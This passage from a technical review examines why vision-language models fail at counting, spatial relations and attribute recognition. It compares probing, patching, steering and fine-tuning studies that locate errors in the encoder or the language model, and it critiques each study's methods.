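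A second task gives better evidence about totals. The model received a board and a string of characters and had to judge whether the number of black stones matched the number of target characters. Its training for this task also stopped at 49 stones. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%), although it could not name any of these numbers. Accuracy began to fall in the middle of that range and was at chance from 100 stones on. The paper's introduction cites a successful match at 110 items, but its results contradict this.

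To make such comparisons, the language model must combine the stones into some overall quantity. That quantity can be rough, since telling 75 stones from 40 characters takes much less precision than telling 75 from 74. *Counting Circuits* found a similar rough sense of quantity in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When asked whether an image contained K objects, for every K from 0 to 100, the model said yes to an unbroken range of numbers. The range was narrow for a few clearly separate umbrellas and wide and unstable for crowded scenes.

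On boards with 50 or more stones, the small model's wrong answers were mostly 49, 5, 6 or nothing. Pang and colleagues take this as a sign that it fell back on memorised numbers. The 5s and 6s may have a simpler explanation. The model writes each digit as a separate token, and in its image training, every answer that began with 5 or a higher digit was one digit long. So a model that correctly began to write 57 would have learned to stop after the 5. If so, part of the collapse comes from the answer format, not from a missing link between stones and numbers.

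Pang and colleagues explain the collapse with their fractured magnitude hypothesis, which holds that the model learns separate, unconnected senses of quantity for images and text. In support, they removed attention heads one by one to find the smallest set that each task needs. The sets for images and text had no head in common in 73.6% of cases. This may be weak evidence of separation, because the language model has only four heads. If each task needed a single head, picked at random, the two would differ 75% of the time.

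### Qwen3-VL-32B on a smaller board

The researchers repeated the tests on Qwen3-VL-32B with 6 × 6 boards and 0 to 20 black stones, each the size of one merged token. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They used only this model because the other open-weight models they tried counted poorly even below ten.

Qwen's accuracy fell once there were more than five stones and approached zero by fifteen, while its accuracy on the equivalent text task stayed above 50%. The summed probe was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes on the language model scored above 99% in the first 40 layers and slightly lower in the last 20 or so.

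These figures again show that the model encodes the individual stones. There is good evidence that the count goes wrong later, because the probe's sum stayed accurate while the model's answers diverged from it once there were more than four stones. But the error could begin when the language model fails to combine the encoded stones, well before it chooses a word.

Qwen3-VL-32B probably fails for a different reason than the small model. The small model had never seen more than 49 stones, whereas Qwen3-VL-32B has presumably seen many pictures with more than five objects. Its wrong answers were also scattered widely around the true number, which looks like rough estimation, instead of piling up at a training limit as the small model's did. In text, its wrong answers were often off by exactly one.

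### Picking out the right objects

Objects are easy to pick out on the Go boards because each stone has its own patch. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) varied this step in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*. Their images show one to nine simple shapes in a 9 × 9 grid on a black background. The question names the shape and colour to count and lists the possible answers. Each image with five objects, for example, was made by adding one object to a copy of an image with four.

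The table gives results for the five models that combine a vision encoder with a language model. For the second column, the researchers added large red circles to images in which the model had to count large magenta ones.

| Model | Only target objects (accuracy in %) | Change with red circles added (points) | Objects clustered (%) | Objects scattered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9 | −20.0 | 59.8 | 77.6 |
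| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5 | −35.8 | 73.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7 | −27.7 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| InternVL3 | 52.3 | −2.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7 | −23.2 | 57.3 | 44.1 |

Four of the five models lost 20 points or more when the image contained similar objects of another colour. Small red stars, which differ from the targets in size, shape and colour, lowered scores less on average, so part of the error comes from deciding which objects to count. InternVL3 was the exception, and it gained several points when the extra objects were stars.

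Most models did better with clustered objects than with scattered ones. Alghisi and colleagues had expected clusters to be harder, because several objects might merge into one patch. They suspect that scattered objects force a model to combine information from distant parts of the image. PaliGemma 2 did much better with scattered objects, so this explanation cannot hold for every model.

Averaged over all the models, accuracy was also more than 8 points higher for circles than for squares, though squares are no harder to add up than circles.

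### A total at the last token

The total is easier to recover from the last token of the prompt. Probes that El-Shangiti and colleagues trained there recovered the true count almost perfectly in Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model itself answered correctly on 67% to 92% of the images, depending on how much the objects varied in colour and shape. InternVL2-1B answered correctly only 24% to 30% of the time.

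Alghisi and colleagues followed the count through the layers with a linear classifier. They trained it on several vectors in turn:

- the average of the encoder's output
- the average of the visual tokens at each layer of the language model
- the last visual token at each layer
- the last token of the whole sequence at each layer

The average of the encoder's visual tokens already contained enough information to solve the task. In the lower layers of the language model, this average gave better results than the last visual token alone, but the difference shrank with depth. At the final layer, the classifier read the count almost perfectly from the last token. LLaVA-OneVision's output layer received the same vector but scored about 30 points lower. The other models behaved similarly, so Alghisi and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the output layer. Retraining only that layer raised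 accuracy on synthetic images by 14 to 21 points.

The near-perfect score may partly reflect the design of the test. The images use 729 layouts, each repeated in 24 combinations of shape and colour. The researchers cross-validated the classifier, training on two thirds of the data and testing on the rest. If they divided the images at random, nearly every test image shared its layout with an image in the training set. A linear classifier on vectors with thousands of numbers could then memorise the count for each layout. Testing only on layouts absent from the training set would rule this out.

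*Counting Circuits* also objects that on such simple images, a linear probe can read the count with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything. This is a fair criticism of the probes on averaged visual tokens, where more objects mean less background, but it does not apply to the last token, which holds no image information at that point.

The larger problem is that blaming the output layer is ambiguous. If the last vector encodes the count in a direction that barely affects the output layer's predictions, the fault could lie in that layer or in the earlier layers that encoded the count that way. Retraining the output layer shows that changing it is enough to help, but not that the fault was there.

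### Two directions for one number

El-Shangiti and colleagues tried to measure this mismatch by comparing their probes for the true count with those for the model's answer. From the weights of each probe, they extracted the k main directions that it reads, as columns of two matrices, U_true and U_answer. They then computed the singular values ρ₁, …, ρ_k of U_trueᵀU_answer and averaged them:

similarity = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_k) / k

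A similarity of 1 means the two probes read the same directions, and 0 means their directions are perpendicular. Similarity was close to 0 for the two types of non-linear probe and higher, but still limited, for linear probes. The pattern also held when the two probes reached their best scores in nearby layers, so a difference in depth does not explain it.

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model stores the true count in one subspace and builds its answer in another. But the two probes were trained on different labels, the true count and the model's answer. For InternVL2-1B, these differ on about three quarters of the images, so one would expect the probes to find different directions even if the model had no separate store for the true count. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two probes trained on the same labels from different random starting weights can also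 end up with different directions, especially if the probes are non-linear. The similarity between two such probes would be the natural baseline. The same caution applies to Gazak and colleagues' results on left and right, since the angle between the readable signal and the output words was just as wide in models that answered correctly.

The steering experiment tests more directly whether the directions matter. The researchers replaced the last token's vector x, which has n entries, with

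x′ = x + α · (‖x‖ / √n) · (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖

Here w_true and w_answer are the probe's weights for the two counts, and α sets the strength of the push. Accuracy rose most, from about 27% to 46%, on images whose objects varied in both colour and shape. On two of the other three sets, it rose only 6 to 8 points. Strong pushes lowered accuracy even in the right direction, starting at around α = 45 on one set. Because the vector has 900 numbers, a push of α = 30 is already as long as the vector itself.

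The researchers steered only InternVL2-1B, the smallest of the four models. The probing covers counts from 1 to 9 in two model families with at most 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the larger numbers at which better models begin to fail.

### Asking the model a second time

El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was wrong. On InternVL2, these probes were nearly perfect. When a probe predicted an error, the researchers asked the model again, with a prompt stating that its first answer was definitely wrong. The table compares this method with asking again on every image.

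| Model and images (accuracy in %) | First answer | Asked again on every image | Asked again when the probe detects an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, mixed colours and shapes | 26.5 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | 34.6 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one colour, mixed shapes | 67.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs from CountBench | 79.9 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

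In the 4B and 8B models, nearly all of the gain comes from the second question, and the detector mainly saves computing time. In InternVL2-1B, the detector matters more, because asking again on every image also makes some right answers wrong.

Correction rates suggest that InternVL2-1B did not already have the right count when its second attempt succeeded. On synthetic images, it fixed only 8% to 17% of the errors that the detectors found, and picking at random among the eight remaining numbers would fix 12.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B fixed 25% to 61%, well above chance, but a model whose first answer was off by one could reach a similar rate by moving one step up or down.

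The error detectors' results also need cautious interpretation. El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained some detectors on the encoder's vectors and concluded that these probably detect crowded images. The models make more errors on images with many objects, so a probe that detects crowding can appear to detect errors.

### When the count leaves the image tokens

*Counting Circuits* used activation patching to find which tokens the answer depends on at each layer, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers. The test set was 100 pairs of images showing black dots on white. The two images in a pair had different numbers of dots, for example three and five, with the shared dots in the same places. The researchers patched one group of tokens at a time, at each layer, and recorded how often the answer changed to the other image's count.

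Before layer 15, copying the image tokens reliably changed the answer. From layer 15 on, this effect dropped sharply, while the effect of copying the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. The model therefore transfers the count in layers 15 to 22. Copying the question tokens had almost no effect at any layer.

The early part of this result is expected. Until attention has moved any information, the two runs differ only in their image tokens, so copying all of those tokens amounts to swapping the images. The patch works equally well whether the tokens hold a total or only separate dots. The timing of the transfer is more informative, but it describes successful counting, because a patch is considered effective only if the model then correctly names the other image's count.

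The direct route also differs from the one Salazar and colleagues found for spatial relations, where information passes through the question tokens. The dot images contain only dots, so the model doesn't need the question to determine which objects to count. The question tokens would probably play a larger part in answering "How many red dots are left of the square?", which adds a colour and a relation.

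InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same shift in effect from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effect of the image tokens also declined with depth, but the last prompt token did not replace them in the same way. The researchers suspect that training left this part of the model underdeveloped. LLaVA-1.5 counted the dots correctly 24% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was within one of the correct number 96% of the time.

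Another probe bears on when a total first appears. The researchers used masks from two other networks to select only the tokens that show the objects, averaged their vectors, and trained a small MLP to predict the count. Excluding the background prevents the probe from using its area as a shortcut. The average over the dots' tokens should be much the same for three identical dots as for eight, unless the tokens also encode information about one another.

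This probe's accuracy started low and rose sharply between layers 15 and 23, so the total becomes readable from the object tokens at about the depth where the answer stops depending on the image tokens. Huang and Chang found a similar mismatch in their counting vision transformer. Either the model computes its total during the transfer, or the total in the object tokens is a by-product that the answer doesn't use.

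According to *Counting Circuits*, *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani et al., 2026) found that count information accumulates in order across layers and tokens. Such a running total would be strongest in the last visual token. The probes of Alghisi and colleagues are consistent with this, since the last visual token gradually caught up with the average of all visual tokens. *Counting Circuits* accepts that count information accumulates, but objects that the study relied on probes of very simple images and did not identify the parts of the network responsible.

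To identify such parts, *Counting Circuits* patched single attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model and found that 43 of the 784 noticeably affected the answer. It then translated each head's output into words with a method similar to the logit lens. The heads divide the work of reading the image and producing the number. For example, head 10 in layer 18 directs 94% of its attention to the image, but its output translates to the right number for only 3% of images. Head 25 in layer 26 directs 31% of its attention to the image, and its top word is the right number 77% of the time. Because the translation step learned to imitate the model's final output, it may make late heads seem closer to a finished count than they are. The order still agrees with the logit lens, in which the right number first entered the top ten words in layers 19 to 26 and ranked first in layers 27 and 28.

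### Favourite numbers in video

Counting repeated actions in a video has the added difficulty that no single frame contains the answer. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tested this with 42,000 clips of 1 to 20 repetitions, some showing people exercising and others showing artificial events such as a flashing disc. On exercise clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, seven general models each came within one of the correct count at most 22.2% of the time, while a specialised counting network did so 65.6% of the time.

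The researchers compared the model's written count with the count from a linear probe trained on 1,000 clips. Both counts come from the final layer's vector at the last prompt token.

| Model and clips (average error in repetitions) | Model's answer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, exercise | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, exercise | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, artificial | 7.75 | 0.62 |
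| Qwen3-VL-8B, artificial | 7.77 | 0.59 |

A Cosmos-Reason2 probe with shuffled labels had an error of 6.57. Longer exercise clips contain more repetitions, so a probe could estimate the count from duration, but a predictor that used only duration had about twice the relative error of the Cosmos-Reason2 probe with correct labels. Khoshnoodi and Bargal conclude that the model encodes the count but fails when it outputs it.

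The evidence is convincing for the exercise clips and weaker for the artificial ones, where the gap is larger. The artificial clips last four seconds, and the models receive 16 frames of each, so there are fewer than two frames per flash above 8 flashes and less than one at 20. Nobody could count the flashes reliably from these frames. The probe can succeed because each number of flashes leaves a typical pattern in the 16 frames, and the training labels match each pattern to its number. A model without such labels has no basis for linking a nearly motionless clip to 16 flashes. Sparse frames do not explain all the errors. On exercise clips with eight frames per repetition, Qwen3-VL-8B's average error was still 2.93 at 5 repetitions and 7.86 at 20.

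The models' answers clustered on a few numbers whatever the clip showed. When the models answered in digits, these were mostly small numbers. When the researchers compared the models' scores for the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL-8B most often chose "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 "eighteen". This change with the answer format suggests that the bias arises on the output side. A number's frequency among the answers correlated moderately with its frequency in text (r = 0.41).

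### The same failure without images

If favourite numbers come from the language model, they should also appear when there is no image. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven text-only models how many items were in bracketed lists of 3 to 15. They trained a linear probe on the vector at the answer position to predict the true count. The table shows results for five of the models on lists of common words.

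| Model | Model's answer right (%) | Probe right (%) | Typical wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2 | 96.2 | a few mid-sized numbers |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2 | 91.9 | a nearby even number |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5 | 97.9 | too low |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4 | 92.3 | a nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7 | 95.8 | mostly 13 to 15 |

On the lists the models got wrong, the probe gave the true number 85% to 96% of the time, against about 7% for probes with shuffled labels. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of ten common words correctly, but only 5% of the lists of eleven. The logit lens showed the right digit becoming more likely in the middle layers and less likely near the end.

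In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) traced a late error of this kind to a single MLP block. The models had to count how often the word "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8. The larger Qwen models (3B and 7B) answered correctly. In the three models that failed, the block that wrote the wrong number was at 85–93% of the network's depth. Separating the words with commas instead of spaces fixed the answer in two of them.

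In Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens favoured "12", not the correct "10", just before this block and "8" after it. Switching the block off changed the answer, so the block matters, but this doesn't establish Venkatesh's conclusion that it overwrites a correct count.

In these text experiments, a longer list makes a longer prompt, so a probe at the end can estimate the number of items from the prompt's length. Venkatesh's probes predicted the count almost perfectly after a single layer in Llama 3.2 1B, which is consistent with their using length. They were also trained on only 13 prompts of repeated words. Ait Hou and colleagues' probe worked only within the range of lengths it was trained on. A probe cannot use length this way on images, because the number of visual tokens in a VLM depends on the size of the image, not on the number of objects.

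Language models also make late errors when writing numbers in text-only tasks, and VLMs built on them may inherit this problem. Inheritance cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL-32B counted better in text than on images, and its image errors were more scattered. If the image provides only a weak or imprecise total, the model would be more likely to output a number it tends to produce anyway.

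Models that make the same error don't necessarily respond to the same fix. Qwen and Gemma 2 27B both tend to replace odd numbers with even ones. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late MLP block, which repaired 20% to 25% of the odd-number errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. Rescaling the block across all lists in Qwen 2.5 32B improved results on even numbers but worsened them on odd ones.

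## What share of errors begins in the encoder?

Probes often recover a count or a relation that the model gets wrong, but a high probe score does not show how many errors each stage causes. Suppose a model counts correctly in 80 of 100 images and a probe reads the right count from 85. The probe could find the right count in only 5 of the model's 20 errors (25%) if all 15 of its own failures fall among them, or in all 20 if its failures fall only on images that the model counts correctly. To divide errors between stages, researchers have to measure the probe's accuracy on the images that the model gets wrong.

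They want to know the share of errors that are use failures:

μ = P(the vectors contain the evidence | the answer is wrong)

The remaining 1 − μ of errors are representation failures. Nobody can observe μ directly, because the answer is wrong in both cases and no label shows whether a vector contains enough evidence. A probe can only approximate that label, and it sometimes misses evidence that is present or detects evidence that is absent.

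### Bounds from an imperfect probe

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) derive limits on μ that allow for both kinds of mistake. They run the same probe on three versions of every image the model got wrong: the original, one that makes the evidence more salient, for example with a box around the object in question, and one that makes it less salient, for example by blurring the object. Neither edit may change the right answer, so a red traffic light must still be recognisably red after blurring.

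Let a be the share of errors on which the probe fires when it sees the original image, a₊ the share on which it fires after the highlighting, and s₋ the share on which it stays silent after the blurring. Then

1 − (1 − a) / s₋ ≤ μ ≤ a / a₊

Take some invented rates: the probe fires on 70% of the errors, fires on 90% after highlighting and stays silent on 75% after blurring.

The probe detects no evidence in 30% of the original errors. If it detects none in at least 75% of the errors that truly lack evidence, those errors make up at most 0.30 / 0.75 = 40% of the total, so at least 60% are use failures. The probe detects evidence in the other 70% of errors. If it detects evidence in at least 90% of use failures, they make up at most 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 78% of the total.

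Both steps depend on an assumption that Veikherman and colleagues call probe dominance. When evidence is present, the probe must detect it at least as often as it reports evidence after highlighting, and when evidence is missing, the probe must report none at least as often as it does after blurring. They argue that the edited images give conservative estimates, because highlighting does not always add evidence and blurring does not always remove it.

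An edit can also be too effective. A box may make an object easier to detect than it is in an ordinary photograph, and blurring may prevent detection more reliably than naturally missing evidence does. If the hypothetical probe detected nothing in only half of the errors that lack evidence, the lower limit would fall from 60% to 40%. Checking the assumption would require knowing which errors lack evidence, which the bounds are supposed to make unnecessary.

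### Estimates for colour, material and shape

Veikherman and colleagues applied the bounds with a probe called VELens, which builds on the logit lens. At each layer of the language model, VELens ranks the right word against its rivals at each visual token that covers an object. If "yellow" outranks eight of the ten other colours at a token, that token scores 0.8. VELens averages the scores over the object's tokens, and a small classifier turns the averages, one per layer, into a yes or no. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and the combined probe is positive only if both probes are.

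Each question was about the colour, material or shape of one object in a photograph and came with a list of possible answers. The 6,074 photographs contain more than 17 objects each on average. The best combined probe ranked a random case with the attribute above a random case without it 95% of the time for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 91% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model | Use failures, estimate (% of errors) | Use failures, lower bound (%) | Most that representation failures can account for (%) |
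|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 | 61.0 | 39.0 |

VELens reads the visual tokens inside the language model, so the last column is also an upper bound on the share of errors that begin in the encoder. The true share may be lower, since the connector could have lost the evidence or the probe could have missed it.

For the less salient images, the researchers added noise to the object while keeping it identifiable. The published lower bounds imply that the probe then detected no evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's. If it detected none in only half of the errors that truly lack evidence, the lower bounds would be 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. The claim that most errors are use failures is therefore much better supported for LLaVA. The upper bound adds little information, because blurring the object's surroundings to emphasise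 it raised the probe's detections in LLaVA only from 86.5% to 88.8%.

The probe may fire too often on ordinary images. A language model that recognises a table may rank "wood" highly because most tables are wooden, whether or not the encoder captured the grain. Noise makes the table harder to recognise, which removes this cue too and would make the probe look more selective than it is. Some of the errors may also be differences in wording. To shorten the lists of answers, the researchers merged similar labels, and "octagonal" became "triangular". A model that calls a stop sign round or square would then be marked wrong, although it may have seen the sign clearly.

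An intervention gives the division some independent support. The researchers increased the attention from all text tokens to the object's region, which corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence but only 12% of the others. However, about three quarters of the supposed use failures remained, and the intervention requires knowing where the object is.

A model can also have a high share of use failures without using evidence badly. If a model makes 30 errors of each kind and a better encoder removes 20 of the representation failures, the share of use failures rises from 50% to 75% although the language model has not changed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found a similar shift in text models that answer factual questions. Failures to recall stored facts cause more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and their share grows with model size. For the same reason, Qwen's lower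 share of use failures does not show that its encoder is worse than LLaVA's. Qwen may make fewer use failures, or the probe may miss more evidence in Qwen, where it is less accurate.

Applying these percentages to relations and counts is conjecture. Colour and material can often be read from a small patch, while shape, which depends on an object's outline, was harder for the probe. Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that VELens would need substantial extensions to test relations or counts.

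### Three meanings of a failure to see

Two other studies each count something different as a visual failure, so their results are not comparable with the VELens estimates. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers to predict whether a model will fail to recognise something or fail to recall a fact about it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) blurs part of an image and compares the encoder's response with the change in the answer.

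| Study | Cases it covers | What counts as a visual failure | Size of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veikherman and colleagues | Wrong answers about colour, material and shape | The probe finds no evidence for the object or the right attribute in the visual tokens | 15.6% of LLaVA's errors, 30.0% of Qwen's |
| Vo and colleagues | Knowledge questions about people, places, species and the like | The whole model fails a yes-or-no recognition test | 6.4–26.4% of questions |
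| Zhang | Questions whose answers barely react to a blur, right or wrong | An encoder probe cannot tell the blurred image from the clean one | No estimate |

### Failing to recognise, failing to recall

Vo and colleagues used questions such as "What year was this actor born?", which require a model to recognise the person and then recall a fact. They first asked whether the image showed the correct person, plant or building, then repeated the question with three wrong names. A model passed if it said yes only to the right name. If it passed but got the original question wrong, they asked that question again with the subject named. A correct answer then meant that the model knew the fact but had not retrieved it from the image.

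Across four open-weight models, recognition failures accounted for 6.4–26.4% of questions about plants and animals and 9.2–22.7% of questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The best models answered only 20.8% and 34.9% of the two sets successfully, so recognition failures make up at most about a third of all failures in either set. The largest group was usually questions that the model still got wrong after the researchers named the subject.

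These recognition failures can arise outside the encoder. The encoder may capture every marking on a moth's wings while the language model doesn't know which species has them. A model that recognises an actor but tends to say yes to everything would also fail. Conversely, a model can pass the test with an image representation too coarse for the question that follows.

The classifiers use the model's vectors from before it starts to answer. The table gives the best classifier's score for each decision, averaged over the four models. Each score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how common the positive cases are, so each has its own baseline.

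| Decision | Best classifier | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the subject? | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Did damage to the image cause the failed recognition? | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| After recognition, is the answer right? | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Does naming the subject repair a wrong answer? | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier could succeed by detecting image damage without any information about what the model can recognise. Vo and colleagues made the damaged images by adding blur, noise and compression until recognition failed, while the other images in this comparison were undamaged. They also chose how many damaged images to include, so the experiment cannot show how often poor images cause errors in practice.

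The last row is barely above its baseline, so the classifiers hardly distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it fails to retrieve. Visual tokens gave the best scores for the two decisions about the image, and the prompt's last tokens did so for the other two. This fits a sequence in which recognition problems appear early, but Vo and colleagues describe their labels as test results, not causes.

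### Blurs that the encoder registers and the answer ignores

Zhang's test leaves out whether the answer is right. A detection model finds the region that the question refers to, such as the spoon in "Is there a spoon in the image?", and Zhang blurs it. The Visual Sensitivity Index measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move:

VSI = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / p′(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability of word w with the clean image and p′(w) its probability with the blurred one. Zhang calls a model insensitive to a question when the index is below 0.05, which still allows the probabilities to change somewhat. For example, if "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and "no" rises from 10% to 20%, the index is about 0.04 with natural logarithms.

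By this measure, six VLMs were insensitive to 40–97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Zhang then took 83 images to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive and trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to tell the blurred copies from the clean ones. The probes were right 72–79% of the time, but the models' most likely next word changed for only 2–11% of the images. Zhang attributes the difference between the two figures, 66 to 71 points for every model, to a failure on the path from the encoder to the output.

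The subtraction exaggerates the gap. A probe that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the gap would still be 50 points if the model's answers never changed. Choosing images because one model's output barely changed also makes a low rate of change likely in similar models.

The more serious problem is that detecting a blur is not the same as having the evidence needed to answer a question the model got wrong. For example, "yes" is still the correct answer when a model is asked whether a slightly blurred photo of a spoon shows a spoon. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B erred on only 10.5% of the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive to blur. On MMVP, its error rate was lower in the least sensitive fifth (15.0%) than in the most sensitive fifth (25.0%).

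A fault in text generation may also account for some of the insensitivity. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 67% of the POPE questions with one meaningless token repeated, and such an output might stay the same whatever changed in the image. This fault cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5 had no such outputs and changed its answer just as rarely on the 83 images. The test supports only the claim that encoders capture some changes that do not affect the output. It does not measure what share of errors begins in the encoder. The 21–28% of cases that the probes misjudged do not measure it either, because each probe had only about 133 training vectors of at least 1,024 numbers, and many of its mistakes may come from a lack of data.

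### Relations and counts

The evidence on spatial relations is split. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) examined errors that seven models made after the researchers added another spatial word to the possible answers. A linear probe on the last token recovered the true relation with 99.8% accuracy. With a blank image, its accuracy was 13.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four relations. Nearly all of these errors are therefore use failures, but they do not represent spatial errors in general because they were selected as errors that the extra option provoked. Encoder probes read the rotations in the Sophon test poorly, so errors there may well include more representation failures.

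*How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) gives a reason to treat attributes and relations separately. The researchers switched off parts of the network and checked whether the effect differed between right and wrong answers. For single spatial relations in VSR, switching off MLP blocks at the object positions had a different effect on right and wrong answers in four of seven relation types, but switching them off at the answer position showed no such difference. Failures to report an attribute arose mainly while the model was forming its answer. If relations go wrong earlier than colours do, the share of use failures for colours is a poor guide to the share for relations. However, the object positions are in the language model's sequence, so the result does not show that relation errors begin in the encoder.

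*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* reports enough data to estimate roughly what share of count errors begins in the encoder. Models see two opposite sides of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and have to give the number of blocks of each colour. Probes on averaged vectors almost always failed at this. The researchers then trained a probe that can attend to individual patches, using 800 objects instead of 100. It recovered all the counts for 61.7% of objects from Qwen3.5-27B's encoder and 65.0% from its connector's output, so there is no sign that the connector loses them. The model itself answered correctly for 3.0% of objects.

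Of every 100 objects, the model got 97 wrong. The probe must have been right on at least 62 of those, even if it was also right on every object the model got right. At least 64% of the errors are therefore use failures. Lucky guesses should add little to this figure, because the probe has to get every colour right at once. For Gemma 4 31B, where the encoder probe recovered 44.7% and the model 4.0%, the same calculation gives at least 42%. The probe's scores were still rising at 800 training objects, so both shares may be too low.

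Such a use failure can still depend on how the encoder presents the evidence. When the researchers drew the same blocks as separate flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. They take this as a further sign that the language model has trouble using the information in the three-dimensional views. But the tiles also spare the model from accounting for hidden blocks and combining two pictures, so an encoder that did more of this might prevent some of the same errors.

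## Which part must be fine-tuned to repair the failures?

Training only the later parts of a VLM should repair an error if the encoder's output already contains the information needed for the right answer, but if that information is missing, only a better encoder will help. Several groups have tested this by training one component with the others frozen and comparing the result with a fully fine-tuned model.

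The comparison gives a recovery share. With A for accuracy,

recovery = (A_part − A_none) / (A_all − A_none)

If training the whole model raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, and training only the language model raises it to 80%, then training the language model alone recovers 30 of the 40 points, or 75%. The shares for different parts need not add up to 100%, because training either of two parts may fix the same errors, or fixing them may require training both.

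### What a repair can prove

As with a component swap, if fine-tuning succeeds with the encoder frozen, the encoder's output already contained what the model needed on the test images.

Repairing a failure by fine-tuning one part of the model does not show that the fault lay in that part. Suppose a connector outputs left-right information in a form the language model cannot use. Retraining the connector would fix this, but so would training the language model to use that form. Training helps wherever a correction is possible, whether before, at or after the fault.

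A failure of encoder-only training is harder to interpret, because the encoder has to produce vectors that the frozen language model can already use. If the language model has never learned to compare two positions, even a perfect encoder will not lead to the right answer.

### Sophon, part by part

In the Sophon test, where small VLMs have to say how a red set of dots differs from a blue one, Gazak and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1,000 examples each. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds a small trainable correction:

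W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

A and B are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension r, here 32, limits how complex the correction can be. For a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix, A and B together have 229,376 weights, compared with 12.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA suits this kind of experiment because researchers can attach corrections to only some layers and can later remove a correction by setting it to zero.

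Gazak and colleagues divided each language model into its last five layers and the earlier layers (the first 23 of 28 or the first 27 of 32). Training only the earlier layers recovered 96–102% of the gain from training the whole language model, while training only the last five recovered between −3% and +17%. The table shows accuracy on a version of the test with equal numbers of each answer, for the three models with the most complete results.

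| Trained part (accuracy in %) | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Idefics3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| Connector | 49.1 | 43.0 | 51.9 |
| Language model without its last five layers | 82.5 | 70.8 | 86.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL falls outside the 96–102% range. Training all of its language model layers gave only 64.6%, and training the earlier layers alone recovered about 177% of the gain from training all of them. Including the last five layers evidently hurt performance.

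Training the encoder alone left three of the four models at 48–53% accuracy and raised Idefics3 by six points. The researchers also trained the encoder and language model together, then deleted one correction at a time to check whether the encoder contributed. Deleting the encoder's correction changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and deleting the correction to the last five language-model layers changed it by at most 1.4. Deleting the correction to the earlier language-model layers brought every model back down to 52–55%, a loss of 18 to 36 points.

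The layers where the logit lens shows the answer emerging are not necessarily the ones to fine-tune. In the trained models, the right word pulls ahead of its opposite only near the end of the network, but training those last layers alone left the choice between the two words at chance. Training only the earlier layers made the right word pull ahead in the last five layers, although their weights had not changed. Gazak and colleagues conclude that the last layers can already turn a relation into a word and that the earlier layers fail to supply the relation in the right form.

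The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets 23 layers against 5. A fairer control would train five layers in the middle. However, the position of the layers probably matters more than their number. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the question tokens take the most information from the image in layers 7 to 18, so changing the last five layers comes too late to affect what they collect.

It is also unclear what the training repaired. The 1,000 examples may have taught the models to reverse the offset between the two sets, as direction questions require, instead of unblocking an existing path. The fast learning does suggest that the evidence was easy to reach. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 54.7% to 78.7% on the mixed test with 500 examples, and a further 9,500 added only about ten points.

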